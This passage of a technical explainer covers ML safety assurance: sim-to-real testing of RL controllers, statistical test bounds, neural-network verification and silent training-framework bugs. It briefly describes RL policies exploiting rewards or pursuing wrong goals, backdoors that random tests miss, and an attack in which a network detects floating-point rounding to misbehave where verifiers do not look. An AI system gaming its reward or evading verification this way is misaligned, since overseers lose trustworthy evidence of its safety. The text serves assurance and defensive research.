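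Training in one simulator and testing in another can guard against simulator errors, although SCSC notes that a second simulator is expensive. Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space*, did this for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. They trained a policy in one simulator and checked it in NASA's own, which uses the same control code as the robot. They then tested it on a real Astrobee floating on air above a granite table, which allowed movement in only one plane, and finally on the station. There the robot stopped short of a target half a metre away, but within the permitted 10 centimetres. Each stage could reveal errors that the previous one had missed.

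Stewart and colleagues also found that the order of training tasks can matter as much as the reward. They trained one policy on the full range of targets from the start and another on 22 levels of increasing difficulty. Both used the same network and reward, but in simulation the first reached about 10 per cent of its targets and the second about 92 per cent. These rates barely changed when the test was repeated with ten random seeds, but the seeds varied only the test, not the training. Given D'Amour's results, one would also want to know how much the success rate varies when a policy is trained again on the same 22 levels from a different starting point.

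A policy can also learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. At Astrobee's first level, the target was always in the same place. A policy that ignored the target and always flew to that place would have earned the full reward. Later levels moved the target, so this strategy would have failed. If two things coincide throughout training, a policy that pursues one earns the same reward as a policy that pursues the other. This is shortcut learning again, but here the policy may competently pursue the wrong goal. Testers have to separate the two things deliberately, for example by moving a delivery robot's destination away from the sign that always marked it in training.

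Policies are also unreliable in states that were rare in training. SCSC describes test coverage for reinforcement learning as the number of state-action pairs tried, and a realistic system has too many pairs to try them all. A small robot with 48 distance readings has up to 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible states even if each reading can only be "near" or "far". Developers therefore sample states, and a random sample will contain few of the rare ones.

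### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

The York method that Hawkins and colleagues wrote assumes that developers have a labelled dataset to check. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it for systems that learn from rewards. They call the result AMLAS-RL. It keeps the original six stages, from setting the scope to deployment, but the data stage now produces three plans instead of datasets:

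- The training plan describes the simulator, how each episode starts and ends, and what the developers will record.
- The internal test plan says how the developers will test their own policy.
- The verification plan belongs to an independent team and, like the verification data in the original method, stays hidden from the developers.

The four data criteria still apply in reinforcement learning. The simulator has to reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those from the real sensors (relevance). Training also has to revisit states where appropriate (balance). Developers record the reward formula in the development log, and testers measure safety separately from the reward, since a policy that exploits a bad reward will score well on it.

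Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, avoid an obstacle, and limit its time in unsafe zones. The developers rewarded it for reducing its distance to the goal, and deducted 0.1 points for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle. The policy passed their 1,000 trials with random starting positions. The verification team then ran 500 more random trials and 250 that began close to the obstacle:

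| | Required | Developers' random trials | Verifiers' random trials | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | No more than 20 per mission | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | No more than 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

There were too few trials to tell whether the policy meets the 60 per cent requirement, because the success rates are so close to it. The time spent in unsafe zones is clearer evidence of a weakness, because it rose by half when the vehicle started near the obstacle. Such starts were too rare in the random trials to affect the average much. Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the data stage to reconsider all three plans.

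The targeted trials did not address another weakness in the example. The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the test results are averaged across missions. A vehicle that spent no steps there on half its missions and 32 on the rest would average 16 and break the limit half the time. The reward does not include the limit either, since it deducts the same 0.1 points for the 21st step as for the first.

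The verification team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The published formulas for this check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Read literally, they require a collision in at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results are sensible, so this may be only a printing error, but the same mistake in a reward formula would train the vehicle to crash. The whole example was simulated, and a trial with a physical robot was still to come.

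### A controller in orbit

Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that a policy trained entirely in simulation controlled a real satellite. The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns by speeding up or slowing down three internal wheels. On 30 October 2025, the policy turned the satellite to a chosen direction and brought the error below 1 degree on every axis in 114 seconds.

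The second version of the policy shows how a requirement can lead to a specific term in the reward. Shortly after launch, the operators limited the satellite's rotation to 20 degrees per second, because faster spinning could stress its antennas and disrupt communication. Djebko and colleagues added a penalty for exceeding 10 degrees per second, which left a margin. They expected that this penalty might encourage the policy to exploit the reward by switching the wheels abruptly between extremes, so they also penalised sudden changes in its commands:

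penalty = 50 × ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

where a_t is the set of wheel commands at step t. They did not rely on the reward alone. A separate conventional program, the Safety Cage, monitored the satellite and switched the policy off if it exceeded a limit.

The real wheels had faults that the simulator did not model. They could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, and they sometimes failed to respond at low speeds. Training had varied the satellite's inertia and the magnetic disturbances acting on it, but never included an unresponsive wheel. The policy still completed its turns, taking 132 seconds in one case where a wheel twice stopped responding.

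The orbital results look closer to the simulation than they were, because Djebko and colleagues mainly compared pointing errors after the satellite had settled. They counted it as settled once it had stayed within 1 degree for 15 seconds, so the definition partly guarantees small errors after that point. The time it remained settled shows the difference better. In the first six of seven turns made at two-minute intervals, the simulated satellite held its final direction for 82 to 104 seconds. The real one held it for only 24 to 76 seconds, so it took longer to settle. The real satellite also had no accurate external reference and estimated its direction from its own gyroscopes. If they drifted, it could slowly turn away from its target while its recorded error stayed near zero.

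## How much can testing and mathematical proof establish about a trained model?

Before testing a pedestrian detector, engineers have to decide which inputs matter. Dstl distinguishes four domains of inputs. The input domain contains everything the software can accept, and most of it is meaningless. There are about 10⁶⁵⁰² possible colour images of only 30 by 30 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. The operational domain contains the inputs the detector is likely to receive in use. It includes the failure domain, which covers inputs that arrive when another component has failed, such as pictures from a broken camera, and the adversarial domain, which covers inputs from a deliberate attack.

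Recorded drives sample the operational domain, but they contain few camera faults and probably no attacks. Testers therefore have to add faults, for instance by blacking out pixels or freezing the picture, and search for changes an attacker might make.

Checking whether the detector's outputs are correct is harder, because testers have no automatic source of correct answers (a test oracle) for street scenes. They can partly avoid this oracle problem by comparing the outputs for an image and an altered copy. If they mirror the image, the boxes should move to the mirrored positions, and if they darken it slightly, the detector should still find the same people. A computer can run millions of these checks without labels. But a detector that misses wheelchair users in both the original and the altered image can pass them all, so someone still has to label a test set.

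### Code, neuron and scenario coverage

Code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network, because a single image can run all of the code. Neuron coverage counts the neurons (the network's basic units) that at least one test image activates. A neuron that no test image activates may respond to something missing from the tests, so testers can use this measure to look for gaps in the tests.

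However, tests can reach full neuron coverage far too easily. In principle, two inputs are enough to show every neuron both on and off. A network's output depends on which combination of its neurons is on, and even a small network of 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Neuron coverage also doesn't measure whether the outputs were correct.

Dstl contrasts mathematical coverage, such as evenly spaced inputs, with coverage that is meaningful in context. Scenario coverage is of the second type and measures how many listed situations, such as a pedestrian crossing in rain at night, the tests include. Testers can compare the list of situations with the operational design domain, which they can't do with a list of neurons, but scenario coverage has the same limits as the grid for training data.

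### Thirty thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the detector fails on an unknown fraction p of the inputs it will meet in service. Testers draw n inputs at random from the same conditions, and the detector handles all of them correctly. It had a probability of 1 − p of passing each test, so if the tests are independent, its probability of passing all of them was

(1 − p)ⁿ

The testers choose a small number δ, such as 0.05, and rule out any failure rate that would have made a perfect result less likely than δ. The largest rate they cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, which gives

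p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

For large n, the right-hand side is close to ln(1/δ)/n. Since ln 20 is about 3, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 in 100 | 42 | 66 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | About 4.74 million |

At 95 per cent confidence, a detector that fails more often than the limit allows still has up to a one in 20 chance of passing every test. If engineers retrain the detector after finding a failure, they must restart the test count because the result is a new model, and models with equal test scores can behave differently outside those tests.

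SMIRK's camera takes a million images in less than 28 hours, so a failure rate of one in a million would still mean about one failure in that time, on average. Labelling three million images to test for that rate would take a person about 8,300 hours at ten seconds each. The labels would also have to be almost perfect, because a wrong label can hide a failure.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but frames from the same video usually are not. Suppose the 30,000 images come from 300 ten-second clips, and the detector either handles every frame in a clip correctly or fails on all of them. The testers then have only 300 independent tests, so they can rule out failure rates above 1 per cent, rather than above 1 in 10,000. Even the clips may not be independent if they all come from the same few streets.

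The formula also assumes that conditions in service match those in the tests. Suppose only 30 of 30,000 independent test images show fog, and the detector passes them all. Its failure rate in fog could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. If the car then moves to a region where 5 per cent of images are foggy, fog alone could cause failures in 0.475 per cent of images, or about 1 in 210. Testers can avoid this mistake by calculating a separate limit for each condition, but each condition then needs its own large set of tests.

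The bound gives no protection against backdoors either, because random tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

### Generalisation bounds and LM-04

In objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants to quantify how well their model will generalise. One approach is a generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on its training data.

A simple bound applies when training could have produced any of M different models. If the n training examples are independent and come from the same conditions as the new inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of those models satisfies

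error on new inputs ≤ error on training data + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound includes ln M because training uses the data to choose among M models, and the more models there are, the easier it is to find one that fits the data by chance. For a network with 13,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, M = 2^416,000. With 10,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 3.8, so the bound allows an error rate of more than 380 per cent and is useless. Reducing the square root to one percentage point would take 1.4 billion examples.

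A separate test set avoids this problem because engineers choose the model before seeing the test data. M is then 1, and 10,000 test examples give a margin of only 1.2 percentage points.

Researchers have developed much tighter generalisation bounds, and EASA's MLEAP project tried several of them on aviation tasks. Galibert and colleagues report that the bounds could give precise limits for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so relying on them could lead engineers to choose the worse model. Because all the bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, they recommend supplementing them with statistical tests, simulations and conformal prediction, which gives a range of possible answers and controls how often the range includes the right one.

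For a deep pedestrian detector, a separate test set is therefore the stronger evidence for LM-04. It still has the weaknesses described above if its images are related or conditions change.

### Reliable on average

Models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. Suppose two models each answer 97 per cent of questions correctly. One has a 3 per cent chance of error on every attempt at every question, while the other always gets the same 3 per cent of questions wrong. If testers ask each question four times, the first model gets all four answers right for 88.5 per cent of questions, compared with 97 per cent for the second.

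*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently language models answer questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are grouped into families of four closely related questions. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They scored 100 per cent when one success in several attempts was enough, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. For the least consistent of the 18 models, the difference between the last two scores was 80 percentage points.

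The best models could evidently do the tasks, but not every time. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. Unlike many language models, a pedestrian detector should give the same output every time it processes the same image. The comparison between related questions is still relevant, because successive camera frames are slightly different versions of one scene. SMIRK's limit on misses in five consecutive images is a consistency requirement, and single-image accuracy is not enough to determine whether the detector meets it.

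### Proving a property for every input

Tests cover a sample of inputs, but formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a defined region. Consider a tiny network that looks at two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and reports a pedestrian if its output y is above 0:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = 0.5 − h₁ − h₂

Many real networks are also built from neurons that output max(0, z), an operation called ReLU. In the original image both pixels have a brightness of 0.5, so y = 0.5 and the network reports a pedestrian. Engineers want to prove that it will still report a pedestrian if each pixel's brightness changes by up to 0.2.

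1. They write the region and the property as inequalities. Both x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and y must be above 0.
2. They calculate the range of each neuron. The difference between the pixels is at most 0.4 in either direction, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.4.
3. They combine these ranges to get a lower limit for the output: 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.3. This is inconclusive. The limit is below 0, but only because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if both could be 0.4 at once, which is impossible.
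4. They split the region into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = 0.5 − (x₁ − x₂), which is at least 0.1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ = 0 and y is again at least 0.1.

The output is above 0 in both cases, so the engineers have proved the property for every pair of values in the region. If each pixel could change by 0.3 instead, the first case would include x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, where y = −0.1. These pixel values are a counterexample, a specific image that the network gets wrong.

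Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so a large network has too many to check one by one. Reluplex, a program that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, reduces the number of cases to check. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, because simplex cannot handle ReLU by itself. Reluplex lets a neuron's input and output temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them, and splits the neuron into two cases only if it needs repeated repairs. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast for every network.

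### From ACAS Xu to 138 million weights

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had compressed the system's lookup tables into 45 small networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible instructions. The drone follows the instruction with the lowest score. One of the ten properties to be proved is that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

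Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved that the property held in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. Each counterexample is a specific encounter between two aircraft, so engineers can check whether it could really happen and correct the advice if necessary.

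The competition's main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them by calculating limits for the neurons and splitting into cases, much like the example above but on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which an AI coding tool wrote over two months, came second with 3,108. The winner's results varied greatly between types of network:

| Network | Property | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
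|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Ten rules about its advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign readers | The answer stays the same after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | The answer stays the same after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | The answer stays the same after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

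The organisers' collaborators often choose problems because they are difficult, so these proportions do not show how often such networks are safe in general. The results for the three networks that read signs are still concerning. The best of them correctly identifies 96 per cent of signs on a standard German test set, but no program in the competition proved that any of the three would give a stable answer under small changes to even one of the chosen images.

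VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, with 138 million weights. Some of its problems allowed a change to only one pixel, and others allowed changes to every pixel. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a faster way to calculate limits for networks of this size, including a version of VGG-16 with 13.6 million neurons. Calculating limits is only part of a proof, because they may be too loose to settle the question. *Veriphi* (2026) applied verification to a model with 105.8 million weights that plans Airbus cargo transport, and proved for four of ten sampled problems that the model's answers tolerate 5 per cent changes to the inputs.

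Some developers train networks to be easier to verify, but this can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include a network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. It classified only 57.2 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the answer both correct and stable for 35.5 per cent.

The verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition returned at least one incorrect result or invalid counterexample, even though an incorrect result lost 150 points and a correct one earned only 10. The organisers cannot catch every false proof. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT received full marks because no program found a counterexample, but the other 77 proofs could still be wrong. Ladner and colleagues want programs eventually to produce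 proofs that others can check.

### Can the requirement be written as a formula?

The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can describe "another aircraft straight ahead" with a few inequalities. They cannot do the same for "every image containing a pedestrian", so for image networks they usually prove something much narrower, such as that the answer stays the same when the pixels of one photograph change slightly. Proving this for 1,000 photographs would still not cover new images that differ more than slightly from all of them. Galibert and colleagues likewise found that most properties engineers can currently verify are local in this way, except for some networks with few inputs.

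Language models also have too many possible inputs to test them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proofs about all inputs are practical only if a logical rule or a formal grammar describes the set of inputs.

One response is to state the requirement in terms of the scene instead of the pixels. Some networks in the competition include an image generator, which turns a distance and four numbers representing the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. α,β-CROWN proved requirements stated in terms of distance for 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12. The proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and a counterexample may arise because the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

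Another approach is to model a physical change, such as a movement of the camera. In one set of 100 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 93 stable, but the allowed movements were so small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, that a moving car would exceed them almost immediately.

Better languages for writing requirements also help. VNN-LIB 2.0, which the competition introduced in 2026, can express more complicated arithmetic than the previous version could, as well as relationships between several networks, such as a requirement that two networks give matching answers. Someone still has to define what a pedestrian looks like, so for perception, proof can support testing but cannot replace it.

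### Proofs about numbers the computer does not use

Most proofs treat a network as a calculation with exact real numbers, while a computer rounds after each operation. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 because that format cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats. Processors that do many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

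Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used differences in how computers round numbers to attack verifiers. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier extra neurons that detect how the computer rounds and change the classifier's answers accordingly. One version identified 98.11 per cent of digits correctly in double precision but 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another scored 0.11 per cent when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11 per cent when it handled ten at a time.

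They then tested ten verifier set-ups, including earlier versions of the methods in α,β-CROWN. All ten detected the version that depended on the number of images. None detected the version that depended on precision, or another that misbehaved only under a rare order of addition. An attacker could therefore supply a network whose proof is valid for exact arithmetic but does not hold on the customer's computer.

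Rounding can also cause problems without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs. Engineers can leave a margin by proving, for example, that y is at least 0.1 instead of just above 0. That margin is enough for the two-pixel network, where rounding errors are around one ten-millionth, but not for a network designed to magnify them.

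A stronger reply is to verify the calculation the car will actually perform. If its computer always adds numbers in a known order and with known precision, a verifier can follow the same steps and include the rounding in its limits. Szász and colleagues agree that this would work, but know of no existing verifier that is reliable when the order can vary. Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps the same number of digits after the point, is another option because its rounding error has a known limit. Engineers can also write the network as ordinary software, usually in C, and verify that program with the number formats it uses.

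All of these replies tie the proof to one implementation, so engineers have to repeat it if they change the model's number format or the chip. Even after a proof, they still need to test the model on the car's own computer. These tests automatically include the computer's rounding, but they can cover only a sample of images.

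## How do software toolkits corrupt training without any error message?

Tests and proofs apply to a finished network, but its weights depend on whether the toolkits trained it as the engineers specified. If a toolkit departs slightly from that specification and the detector misses more pedestrians as a result, the engineers will probably look for the cause in their images or choice of model.

### The training stack

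Each training step passes through several layers of software. The first is a data loader, which reads the examples and groups them into batches. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a data loader in Colossal-AI, a library for training large models, that failed to move through its batches and kept loading identical prompts.

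A machine-learning framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, runs the network on the batch, calculates the loss and updates the weights. The size of each update depends on a setting called the learning rate. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) reports that a user of Keras, a simplified interface to TensorFlow, changed the learning rate to zero partway through training. The model's only weight should have stayed at 0.90, but after ten more steps it was 0.005 because Keras had ignored the change.

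To update the weights, the framework needs the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each weight. It calculates the gradient by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. Numerical kernels, small programs for operations such as multiplying arrays, do the arithmetic. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in both PyTorch's automatic differentiation and its kernels. PyTorch gave a wrong gradient for hardswish, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, and wrong results for an operation that multiplies two arrays and adds the product to a third.

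If a model is too large for one graphics processor (GPU), a distributed-training library divides the work among many. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in one such library, DeepSpeed, during the training of the language model BLOOM in 2022. The job used 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Several GPUs held identical copies of some small layers, but DeepSpeed limited the size of those layers' gradients on only the first GPU, so the copies diverged. The loss and accuracy looked normal. The developers noticed the fault after ten days, while investigating a different error.

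The damage appears when training ends and the copies have to be merged into one. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model and found that merging the copies raised the test loss by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000.

Training may also use a compiler, which rewrites the program to make it run faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) calls compilers critical but understudied.

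### Why the loss still falls

Training reduces the loss that the software actually computes, so it can partly compensate for a fault. For instance, if a faulty kernel halves one layer's output, training can double the weights in the next layer.

A wrong gradient usually lowers the loss too. Let g be the correct gradient, ĝ the faulty one and η the learning rate. One small update changes the loss by about

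−η (g · ĝ)

where g · ĝ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The loss falls whenever this sum is positive. Suppose that g = (3, 4) and a fault sets the second entry to zero, so that ĝ = (3, 0). The sum is then 9 instead of 25. The loss falls about a third as fast as it should and the second weight never changes, but an engineer sees only a curve that slopes downwards less steeply. Difficult data or a low learning rate could produce the same curve.

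Engineers still rely mainly on such curves. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) describes the usual signals as coarse, noisy and of little help in diagnosing many errors.

### The gradient-accumulation bug

Several widely used libraries shared a simple mistake of this kind until October 2024. Large batches need a lot of memory, so engineers often split them. *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, the company behind the Transformers library, illustrates this with a GPU that processes eight examples at a time. The GPU adds up the gradients from four such parts before updating the weights, which should have the same effect as one batch of 32.

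For a language model, the loss is an average over tokens, the words or word fragments in the text. Suppose one part of a batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct average is

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.1

The libraries instead averaged the two means:

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The gradient is wrong in the same way. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty formula gives a token in the short part a weight of 1/20 and one in the long part 1/180, so tokens in the short part count nine times as much. The two formulas agree if every part has the same number of tokens, so a test with texts of equal length cannot reveal the fault.

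*Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, reports that one researcher noticed the problem in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Unsloth kept the total batch at 16 texts and found that the loss rose with the number of parts the batch was split into. When it removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves matched, so the fault lay in that division and not in rounding, which some people had blamed. Unsloth also offers a proof that the faulty loss is always too high, but the proof assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the short part in the example had a mean loss of 1.0 and the long part 2.0, the faulty average would still be 1.5, which is below the correct average of 1.9.

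Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the fault to a default loss function that each model in its Transformers library included for convenience. The function returned the average loss for whatever batch it received, and the library's training program used it without allowing for batches that arrived in parts. The corrected version adds up the losses of all the tokens and divides by the total number of tokens across all the parts. Hugging Face shipped a fix within 24 hours of learning about the problem, which it said had been in the library for some time.

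The same fault occurs when several GPUs share a batch, because each GPU has only its own token count. *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), a follow-up by a member of the Transformers team, explains that an exact result requires the GPUs to exchange these counts, which takes extra time. The follow-up leaves users to decide whether the added precision is worth the delay.

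Pedestrian detectors could have the same bug, even though they don't process tokens. If the loss is averaged over the pedestrians in each part of a batch, each person in a nearly empty street will count for more than each person in a crowd.

### Two bugs that misled researchers

The averaging fault persisted after 2024. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found it in two more training libraries, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. They also found a worse bug, dating from September 2024, in DeepSpeed, which both libraries can use. When DeepSpeed kept part of the calculation in ordinary memory to save space on the GPU, only the gradient from the first part of each batch reached the optimiser, the code that updates the weights. If a batch had four parts, three quarters of its examples had no effect.

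Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with OpenRLHF and corrected the bugs separately and together. They trained each version three times and averaged its scores on six tests, mostly of mathematics:

| Version of OpenRLHF | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging corrected | 49.1 |
| DeepSpeed corrected | 53.4 |
| Both corrected | 54.0 |

Training with verl, a separately written library, produced a score of 53.8, which suggests that no other large fault remained. Without that comparison, 48.3 would have looked like a reasonable result for this model and data.

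Many researchers had accepted such results and reported that their new training methods beat the standard one. But the DeepSpeed bug lowered only the standard method's scores, because the new methods ran on verl, which does not use DeepSpeed. The averaging bug also affected the code for some of the new methods. With the bugs corrected, the standard method beat every new method that Limozin and colleagues evaluated, by at least 3.8 points on mathematics. One of the earlier comparisons was unfair because of poorly chosen settings, not a bug. Similar bugs could mislead engineers who choose a detector's design by experiment, and they would then record a false reason for the choice in their development log.

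### What the bug reports show

Two older studies looked at how often reported bugs were silent. Tambon and colleagues started with 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras. Three reviewers selected the 77 bugs that developers had confirmed and fixed, that people could reproduce, and that caused no crash, hang or error message. Wrong calculations made up 29.9 per cent of these, wrong parameter settings 20.8 per cent, misleading messages 19.5 per cent and errors in saving or reloading a model 13 per cent. One model's accuracy fell from 100 per cent after training to 50 per cent after its user saved and reloaded it.

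*Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,000 bugs, 250 each from TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. Crashes accounted for 51.4 per cent, and wrong behaviour without a crash for 24.3 per cent. The code for individual operations had the most bugs, at 260. The data end in October 2021, and the frameworks have changed a lot since, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

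In a 2025 study, Yu and colleagues examined 308 fixed bugs in the distributed training toolkits DeepSpeed, Colossal-AI and NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Crashes were again the most common symptom, followed by incorrect results. Dividing the work among processors introduced new causes of bugs, such as faulty communication between machines. Almost half of the fixes changed no more than ten lines of code, but finding the right lines could be hard. One bug appeared only when someone trained a large model on eight high-end GPUs, so a user with less hardware could not reproduce it.

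Nine of the 308 bugs came from Megatron-LM and 168 from DeepSpeed. This difference is poor evidence that Megatron-LM is more reliable, because the study included only reports that developers had labelled as bugs and linked to a fix.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. The user's code and the framework each caused 32 per cent, mathematical operations and hardware 12 per cent each, and compilers 8 per cent. A team that reviewed its own code perfectly would have prevented only about a third of these errors. But all four studies include only bugs that somebody noticed and diagnosed, so we cannot infer from them how many remain hidden.

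### Comparing implementations

Some checks take only a few minutes. An untrained network that chooses among ten equally common classes should have a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3, and it should be able to memorise a single small batch. *torchtest2* (2026) describes an earlier tool that runs such checks. To test tools of this kind, the paper plants silent bugs in working models and records which tools detect them.

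Differential testing looks for subtler faults by running the same calculation in two implementations and comparing the results. It needs no test oracle, because a tester can see that two results differ without knowing the right answer. CRADLE, an early tool, ran existing trained models on different frameworks. The later tools LEMON and Audee also altered the models to reach more of the frameworks' code. Chen and colleagues warn that randomness in machine learning can make this method raise false alarms or miss real bugs.

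Comparing two implementations also misses any fault that both share. Zhang and colleagues found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, and a comparison between an ordinary processor and a GPU would have missed 30 of them. They used a fuzzer, a tool that generates large numbers of test programs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, which can be detected without an oracle (a way to judge whether a result is correct). Their fuzzer, TransFuzz, takes its oracles from old bug reports.

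TransFuzz uses language models to read 7,466 reports about PyTorch and extract what went wrong, under what conditions, and how the user could tell. It then finds functions with a similar purpose and writes tests to check them for the same mistake. Many of these tests are wrong at first. For example, one report described multiplication giving different answers for a × b and b × a, so TransFuzz applied the same test to a function that returns the remainder after division. The order should matter for that function, since 7 divided by 3 leaves 1 and 3 divided by 7 leaves 3. A second stage, which also uses language models, filters out such mistakes.

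Of the 31 silent bugs, 23 had been in PyTorch for more than three years. Seven only displayed a wrong message and could not harm a trained model. TransFuzz also found 48 crashes in PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, for a total of 79 new bugs.

### Rules for a training run

Fuzzing tests a framework in advance, but some faults appear only with a particular model, dataset or number of GPUs. TrainCheck, a tool by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, therefore monitors the training run itself. It checks training invariants, which are rules that should hold at every step. For BLOOM, the rule would have been that all copies of the same layer have the same weights.

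Writing these rules by hand would take too long, so TrainCheck infers them from programs that work correctly, such as official tutorials. It records what happens during training, proposes rules that fit the record, and works out when each one applies. The BLOOM rule, for example, must apply only to layers that the GPUs hold as full copies, because it would raise constant false alarms on layers split across GPUs, which hold different weights.

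Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries. It is not designed to detect poor design choices, such as a bad learning rate, and it may miss a fault that was also present in the examples it learned from.

### Telling a bug from rounding error

Distributed training should give the same result as training on one GPU, and the single-GPU program is simpler and so less likely to be wrong. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses the single-GPU program as a trusted reference. But even a correct distributed program gives slightly different results, because it adds numbers in a different order and rounds differently. Large models often use a number format called BF16, in which rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4 per cent.

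TTrace measures how much difference to expect from rounding before it looks for bugs:

1. It runs one training step of the reference program and records the results of each layer and the gradients.
2. It runs the reference again with tiny random changes to the input, about as large as a rounding error. A layer that magnifies these changes would also magnify rounding errors.
3. For each recorded array, it calculates the relative difference between the two runs, ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It uses these differences to set a limit for each array.
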